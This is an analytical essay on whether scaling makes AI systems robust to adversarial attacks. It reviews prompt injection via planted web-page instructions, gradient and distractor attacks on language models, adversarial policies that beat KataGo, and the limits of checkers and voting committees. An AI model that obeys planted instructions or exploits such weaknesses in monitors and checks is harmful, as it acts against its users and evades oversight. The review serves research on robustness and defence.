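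The distinction is less clear when an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process. Suppose a model summarising a web page obeys a sentence on the page ordering it to send an email. It sends the email competently but fails to recognise that text on a web page has no authority to give orders. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to separate data from instructions among the conditions for safe behaviour, so this failure is at least partly one of ability.

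### What size does by itself

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) mostly tested models' abilities. They turned language models from two families into classifiers by replacing the last layer and fine-tuning each model on 20,000 examples. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Three of the tasks were recognising spam, telling whether a film review was positive, and telling whether the first word of a text was longer than the second. The other three involved matching passwords and judging whether answers were helpful or harmless.

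Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. The weakest attack tried random strings, and the strongest used the model's gradients to choose the string. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model classified the text correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards.

Size alone gave no consistent protection. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing the parameters from 124 million to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

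On the word-length task, accuracy on unaltered texts rose from about 88% for the smallest Pythia model to 96% for the largest, yet the larger models were no harder to attack. These results are more favorable to scaling than those for ordinarily trained image networks, which keep almost no accuracy under strong attack at any size tested. But they don't support the idea that models automatically become robust as their general performance improves.

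Extra computation helped attackers much more predictably. The success rate rose smoothly as the attack ran longer, against models of every family and size. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker stopped early.

### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the gradient attack. In each round they attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training has often lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

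Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more computation, and the total computation was higher. A larger model therefore helps a developer who is short of attacked examples but has enough computing power.

The classifiers had trained only against strings at the end of a text. When Howe and colleagues moved the string to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones kept much less. When the string came at the beginning, models of every size remained vulnerable. As with the masked pictures in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, training against one kind of addition carried over only partly to others, though it carried over somewhat better in larger language models.

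### Who gains when both sides spend more

An attacker can respond to adversarial training by spending more too. For Pythia's spam classifiers, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time after the defender had spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted the two amounts on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line for each size of model. Such a line corresponds to the formula

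A = k · Dˢ

D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, and s is the slope of the line. The constant k varies between models, and models with a larger k are harder to attack.

With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double its compute each time the defender did to keep the same success rate. The slopes were below 1 for every model size tested, so if both sides doubled their compute, attacks would succeed more often than before. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 1.41 times as much compute to match a doubling by the defender, and only ten times as much to match a hundredfold increase.

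Larger models had higher lines, which could eventually outweigh the poor slope. The table below shows how, using invented values of k and a slope of 0.5.

| Computation spent on defence | Attack on a small model (k = 1) | Attack on a large model (k = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |

When the defence uses 10,000 units, attacking the small model takes a hundredth as many, while attacking the large one takes twice as many. At a million units, attacking the large model also takes fewer units than defending it. A slope below 1 eventually favours the attacker on any one model, so the defender can stay ahead only by moving to larger models. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence might win in the long run if the trend with model size continues. Nobody has tested that trend beyond 12 billion parameters in this setting.

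The comparison leaves out one advantage for the defender, who does adversarial training only once. The attacks in the study were fitted to each text separately, so an attacker would have to spend compute again on every new text. But the slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, and real attackers choose their own methods.

Zaremba and colleagues report that Wang's billion-parameter network kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of size 4/255, which also suggests that scaling up adversarial training helps image models more than the collection by Croce and colleagues implies. It is less clear whether larger language models better resist attacks on their refusals, which can transfer between models. Larger safety-trained Qwen2.5 models resisted better in tests by Howe and colleagues, but Zaremba and colleagues cite a comparison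 in which models pretrained with more computation resisted less.

### More computation at answering time

A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether this makes attacks succeed less often on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's three lead authors, apparently argued against Branwen that scaling up pretraining without adversarial training has brought little or no robustness, and the paper takes the same position.

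In the main experiments, a model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. The rate sometimes rose at first, because a model has to do some reasoning to follow an instruction such as multiplying by seven. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model used enough computation.

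The models had no adversarial training against these attacks and no information about what kind of attack to expect. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning does not depend on a list of the changes an attacker may make, and it also improves performance on ordinary problems. If computation at answering time counts as scale, this is therefore the clearest case so far of robustness increasing through scale alone.

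Zaremba and colleagues also found that more computation did not help in some cases. In tests with requests for harmful information, an automated attacker kept finding wordings that did not clearly break the rules, and even human raters often disagreed about the answers. More computation helps a model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't settle what a vague one means. These attacks targeted the model's restraint, and their success reflects unclear rules more than any inability to reason.

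Two other exceptions concern the models' reasoning. Some inputs led o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted them. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where a model used the most computation than in cases where it used a typical amount. In some of these high-computation cases, the model apparently reasoned in unproductive loops.

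The evidence on images is weaker. The researchers gave a version of o1 pictures that another team had altered, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. These pictures had fooled an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4V, 45% of the time. With more reasoning, o1 classified more of them correctly, but it also did better on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain may come from better recognition in general. All the attacks were transferred from other models, and a direct attack on o1's image input might have been much more successful.

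Later work found that the benefit depends on the model and on whether its reasoning is exposed. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues got similar gains from smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but more reasoning consistently made the models less robust if the reasoning steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. It also reports that differences in model size do not explain this. A developer who wants robustness from longer reasoning may therefore need adversarial training first.

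### A fact about cats

The attacks on o1 gave the model a false instruction to follow. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead added sentences that hardly bear on the problem. Their method, CatAttack, is named after a sentence about cats sleeping for most of their lives. Another sentence gives advice about saving money, and a third is a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They assume that people would ignore such additions, which is plausible for the sentence about cats but less certain for the suggested number.

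Rajeev and colleagues started with 1,618 mathematics problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, and an automated search found misleading versions of 574 of them. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, answered 114 of these versions incorrectly, a transfer rate of about 20%. But when people checked the successful cases, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. If these proportions hold for all 114, about 55 were real errors, and the transfer rate was closer to 10%.

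They then added the three sentences to 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without them and 4.5% when a problem counted as wrong if R1 failed it with any of the three. R1 had three chances to fail each problem in the second case, so the rate would have risen even if the sentences had no effect. A model that made random errors on 1.5% of its attempts would get at least one of three attempts wrong about 4.4% of the time. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the true baseline is probably lower than 4.4%. The results for single sentences are a fairer test. On R1, the suggested number appears to have doubled the error rate and the advice about saving to have multiplied it by 1.7, while the cat fact had no effect. With 225 problems, these differences amount to only a few extra mistakes.

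The transfer from V3 to R1 is also weak evidence that all language models share a fault, because the two models come from the same family. The stronger model may have inherited the weakness, as with the fine-tuned speech models. The additions do seem to have an effect outside that family. They made o1's answers at least 1.5 times as long in 26% of cases, though the length of its answers would vary somewhat anyway.

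Irrelevant text can lower accuracy much more when it looks relevant. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes earlier work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who added a clause to school mathematics problems that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. This lowered models' accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning, much as Chollet does from models' sensitivity to wording.

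### Newer models and meaningless words

Models released in 2026 are much steadier on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

Individual answers were less stable, because the made-up words helped on some questions and hurt on others. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the words and 20 times without, and corrected for chance variation. On the 10% of exam questions where the words hurt most, accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5, 26 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Mistral Large 3. Newer models were not always more stable, since the older GPT-4.1 lost 20 points, fewer than GPT-5.4.

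The affected questions differed from model to model. On the exam questions, the correlation between two models' changes averaged zero. Noisy measurements alone don't explain this, because the method did detect a shared pattern within one model. When GPT-5.4 received different kinds of irrelevant text, such as web pages or random tokens, the changes had an average correlation of 0.37. These failures therefore don't support the limits argument's first premise. But nobody had chosen the made-up words to cause errors, and an attacker who searched for text that did might find some that worked on several models.

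Letting the models reason reduced the problem but did not remove it. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its loss on the worst-affected exam questions shrank from 20 points to 6. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning gave most of the benefit, and going from medium to high effort did not reduce the worst losses further. Training for better performance sometimes made models more sensitive to the made-up words. In the published intermediate versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, sensitivity grew as the model became more capable during pretraining. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was also more sensitive after the final stages of training than before them.

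Other studies linked longer reasoning to lower accuracy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated conversations or misleading passages to problems from eleven datasets, and models were less accurate when they wrote longer chains of reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that answer questions about pictures. These findings may be compatible with the benefit from a higher reasoning setting, because a model may write more on a problem when it is already confused. Similarly, the o1 models failed more often in their longest chains, even though asking them to reason more helped on average.

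### Distraction and model size

The effect of size varies with the type of distraction. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that larger models coped better than small ones with arithmetic errors inserted into their own reasoning steps. The drop was only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, size helped only slightly against misleading passages, which lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 44% and that of a 30-billion-parameter one by 41%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score without distractions, still lost 38%.

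In two other studies, larger models were not clearly more robust. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters consistently resisted distracting tasks better than one with 8 billion. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to solve short logic puzzles among irrelevant rules. A 9-billion-parameter model made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy fell to 65% with only 64 rules.

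In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest decline in robustness with size. They asked models to translate, edit or otherwise process texts that each contained three stray notes, such as "Output as JSON". A model passed if it did the task correctly and ignored all three notes. With reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 38% for one with 235 billion. Reasoning lowered the pass rate for small and medium-sized models of the standard design, but raised it for the three Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token, including the largest.

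The small model could have scored higher without understanding the user better. It may have treated the whole text as material to process, while the large model recognised the notes as instructions and wrongly acted on them. These failures seem to come from applying a useful ability, recognising instructions, too readily. Su and colleagues improved robustness by up to 15.5% with reinforcement learning that rewarded models for doing the task and ignoring the notes, without weakening their general instruction-following. The decline with size is therefore at least partly a result of what training rewards.

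## Whether a system can be generally capable and still be exploitable

The third premise of the limits argument is that a generally intelligent system would not fail on adversarial examples. Go is a good test of whether great ability rules out such failures, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person and every game has a definite winner. A Go program also faces an opponent trying to beat it, so we might expect it to become robust as it learns to win.

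### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's liberties). Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. They then trained an adversary, a second program, only to beat one fixed version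 of KataGo. Attacks on images alter the input directly, but this adversary had to use legal moves to reach positions that KataGo misjudged.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a hand-written rule against premature passing stopped it completely. When they repeated the attack on the patched program, the new adversary found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

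| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so even at Go alone these players do not fit on one scale from weak to strong.

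People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's game records and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, although even the best human players almost never beat such programs. But the expert beat Leela Zero with the ring strategy, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. A transfer test with the adversary alone would have badly underestimated how widely these programs share the weakness, because the adversary's exact way of playing transferred poorly.

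### Three defences and what beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of the program's practice games from positions that already contained rings. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer won when KataGo used even a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

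In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a longer run of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended system.

| System | Computation used to train the adversary, relative to the system | Games won by the adversary |
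|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo in May 2024, after practice on rings | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The last adversary's training compute looks high relative to the transformer's because the transformer had little training and because the figure includes all the training of the original adversary, from which the new one started. The additional training took less compute than training the transformer did.

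All four adversaries in the table won by capturing rings of stones. The rings differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a person defending against them. The defended networks had learned to handle the rings they trained on, but this generalized poorly to new ones.

Another adversary used a different trick to win 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about this research, Wu wrote that the rule almost never affects which move is best. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule.

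The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the system from the nine-round defence at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened the system's ordinary play, and the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Adversarial training can similarly reduce image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between robustness and playing strength, so a better training method might avoid the loss.

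In an earlier thread, *Go has been un-solved*, Wu offered an explanation for the weakness. A simple method of passing information about liberties from stone to stone would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so a network gains little in training by replacing it with a more complicated method that is always right. He was more than 70% confident that the main causes were convolutional networks and a shortage of data. The transformer's failure counts against the first cause, but the second remains plausible because rings rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, and Wu notes that they can lead to an enormous variety of fights. Similarly, Marcus's small networks failed on odd numbers because nothing in their training made the correct rule more useful than a simpler one.

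Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%, and the mixed network also played better Go. But KataGo's own defence had also worked well against known attacks until someone trained a new adversary.

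Both Go teams suggested training a system against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two such methods in a different two-player setting. The methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but an opponent trained against each one still won more than half the time.

### What Go can tell us about general systems

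The Go results show that great ability in a task does not guarantee robustness in it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which is better than that of people or strong programs, from perfect play, which is choosing an optimal move in every legal position. Self-play pushes a program towards superhuman play much more strongly than towards perfect play. Suppose rings decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and a program loses all of those games. Fixing the weakness would raise its win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent who can force a ring in every game would beat it nearly every time.

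Better play removed the crude weaknesses that anyone might stumble on, but not the ones that took a trained adversary to find. Wang and colleagues tested a strategy of random moves near the edge of the board. Without search, a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to this strategy, and the strongest version, playing black, lost 45%. Letting the strongest version search with just four visits per move made the strategy ineffective.

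But KataGo is small. Ju and colleagues' six-block network has layers as wide as KataGo's and 7.1 million parameters, so the 40-block KataGo of 2022 probably has fewer than 50 million. The largest language model that Howe and colleagues attacked is about 300 times bigger than that KataGo network. Branwen's objection that failures of small networks are weak evidence about large ones therefore still applies, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

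KataGo also only plays Go. A supporter of the third premise could say that a general system would work out from the rules that a surrounded ring is in danger, as an amateur does, even if it had never seen one. Tseng and colleagues instead regard Go as an unusually easy case, because the attacker has few legal moves and the programs are so far above human level, and they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. But they also point out that self-play produces a narrow range of experience. Language models learn from far more varied material, so they could be either easier or harder to make robust than Go programs.

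### The capability record

The results most relevant to Chollet's version of the limits argument come from ARC-AGI, his own puzzle test. In its second version, ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Alberto recalls how hard this version had seemed a year and a half earlier in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

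The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the goal as well as the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people solved every game, while all the leading models tested at launch in March 2026 scored below 1%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra in the standard test setup. A system that takes twice as many actions as a capable human to finish a level gets only 25% for that level, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the system failed to solve the games.

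These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Deep Learning with Python* that models can't handle problems unlike their training data. The textbook's claim that scaling has brought no progress is harder to test, because the newer systems differ from older ones in more than size.

Some of the gain clearly came from the way a model runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that the same model, with identical parameters, scored 38.3% when it kept that reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

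Training aimed at this kind of problem may explain another part. Anthropic has not said what produced Opus 5's improvement, but The Decoder considers reinforcement learning and specially labelled data plausible causes, since Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. An older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with software that people had written specially for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

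A high score on ARC-AGI does not always require a large model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that the company trained only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one processor. The company reports that the network solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in the first version but only about 17% in the second. A good result on the first version is therefore weak evidence of general ability, while the second is harder for a specialised system to master.

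This evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from larger models and more data. If scaling means only those two things, Chollet can still say that scaling alone did not produce these scores. But his point then matters less for where AI is heading, because developers now combine larger models with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If scaling also includes the computation these methods use, the progress is evidence against a limit on the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

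### The sceptics' reply

A benchmark score is an average, and a sceptic can reply that intelligence should also be dependable. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of addition problems. It becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it only approximates the method taught in primary school. The book says large language models get about 70% of such sums right unless they can run code. That figure is probably out of date for the best models, but a model can still be nearly always right without having learned the correct method.

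Occasional mistakes matter more in longer tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Improving average accuracy still helps a great deal, since at 99.9% per step the system completes the task without a mistake 90% of the time. Both figures underestimate how often a system succeeds if it can notice and correct its errors.

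When an adversary is involved, errors no longer occur at random, because the adversary can steer the system towards its rare weak spots, as with the rings in Go. Language models show a milder gap between average performance and individual cases, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests with made-up words. So the sceptics are right that rising scores do not show that a system is reliable against an attacker. Whether being exploitable also makes a system less intelligent depends on what general capability includes.

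### Three readings of general capability

Many definitions of general capability require breadth, meaning good average performance across many kinds of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote one from Google DeepMind, under which artificial general intelligence is at least as capable as people "at most cognitive tasks". A system can meet this definition and still fail badly at some tasks, and it can perform well on average and still fail on rare inputs. Adversarial failures are compatible with general capability in this sense, so the third premise is false and the limits argument is unsound.

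Chollet replies that such failures are symptoms of a wider difficulty with anything new, which may well be true of a system whose environment is full of surprises. But breadth of ability should then be measured on new tasks, and the ARC-AGI scores show it increasing. In Go, a shallow grasp of rings of stones affected ordinary play so little that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited it in the years before their study.

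A stricter reading requires reliability against an adversary. Perfect play is too strict a standard, since no person achieves it either. Tseng and colleagues propose a more reasonable one, which they call human robustness. A system is human-robust if an all-knowing observer, able to hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point, could find no moment at which that person would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. None of the Go programs passes, because an amateur could avoid the fatal mistakes almost every time.

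This standard is harder for a system to meet than beating people. The observer chooses the moment, so the person doesn't have to find the critical position, and KataGo would still easily beat the same amateur in an ordinary game. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and by how quickly a system's results against that adversary improve as the system searches more.

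If general capability includes this kind of reliability, the third premise is true by definition, and the limits argument depends on whether scaling removes the failures. The argument is strongest under this definition. Ordinary training has left image classifiers open to attack at every size tested, and in Go it produced superhuman programs that lose to a beginner's strategy. But training against attacks made KataGo harder to attack, and larger image and language models also benefit from such training. The evidence therefore supports a practical limit on present methods more than a permanent one. This limit applies only to systems that must withstand an attacker, so it does not rule out a system with broad ability that fails under attack.

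Yudkowsky is concerned with whether a system's concepts still match ours when a powerful search looks for cases where they differ. He does not think human-level ability requires such a match, so a mismatch would be a reason to distrust a capable system, not evidence of a limit on capability.

Go illustrates only part of the danger. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is a learned concept that is almost always accurate, but an adversary found positions where it is far off. The rules of Go determine who has won, so KataGo was failing at the task it was trained for. No rule settles the disputed cases of a concept such as "a plan that people would approve of", and a system could keep achieving what it was trained to achieve while departing from what people meant. Neither the Go studies nor the ARC-AGI scores measure this kind of failure.

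### Whether checks and other systems can compensate

A system with exploitable parts might still be reliable as a whole if something catches its mistakes. KataGo's search does this by testing a proposed move against possible replies. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in all five positions they tested that KataGo had misplayed at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move at 1 billion.

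Searching further helps less than it could because the search uses the same network to decide which continuations to explore. The adversary had also adapted to opponents that search more. KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture when it used 10 million visits, compared with 6.4 moves when it used 1,600. Longer reasoning in language models has the same problem when the model that checks an answer has the same blind spot as the model that wrote it.

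A tool that works differently from the network doesn't share its blind spots. A language model that runs code can add two numbers exactly, and the hand-written rule against early passing defeated Wang and colleagues' first adversary in every game. That rule worked because people could state precisely when passing is safe. But it didn't fix KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones, and it annoyed human opponents by making KataGo play on in games that were already decided. Tools can therefore make a system reliable where someone can specify a correct answer in advance, but people want general systems to make many judgments for which no one can do that.

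Another option is to let several systems vote. Suppose three systems each fail on 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, a majority fails on only 2.8%. If half of each system's failures are common to all three, a majority fails on about 5.8%, and adding more systems cannot bring the rate below 5%. An attacker who can find those common failures will use them every time, so the actual rate could be higher than these estimates.

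The rate at which attacks transfer between models can indicate how much of a weakness they share, but a low rate can mislead. The adversary trained against KataGo won only about one game in twenty against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so a committee of the three would look fairly safe. The human expert's success suggests otherwise, because an attacker who understands the weakness can adapt the attack to each program. Attackers can also prepare for a committee by developing an attack against many models at once, as Liu and colleagues did with image classifiers. Voting protects best when the members learned from different data by different methods, and very little when they are all versions of one public model.

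A checker can be useful even if it is much weaker than the system it checks. An amateur could have stopped nearly every one of the attacks on KataGo, because amateurs don't misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones the way KataGo does. But a team of the two would need to know when to follow the amateur's judgment. KataGo is right in almost every disagreement in an ordinary game, so the team would play at an amateur level if it always deferred to the amateur, but would still lose its ring-shaped groups if it never did.
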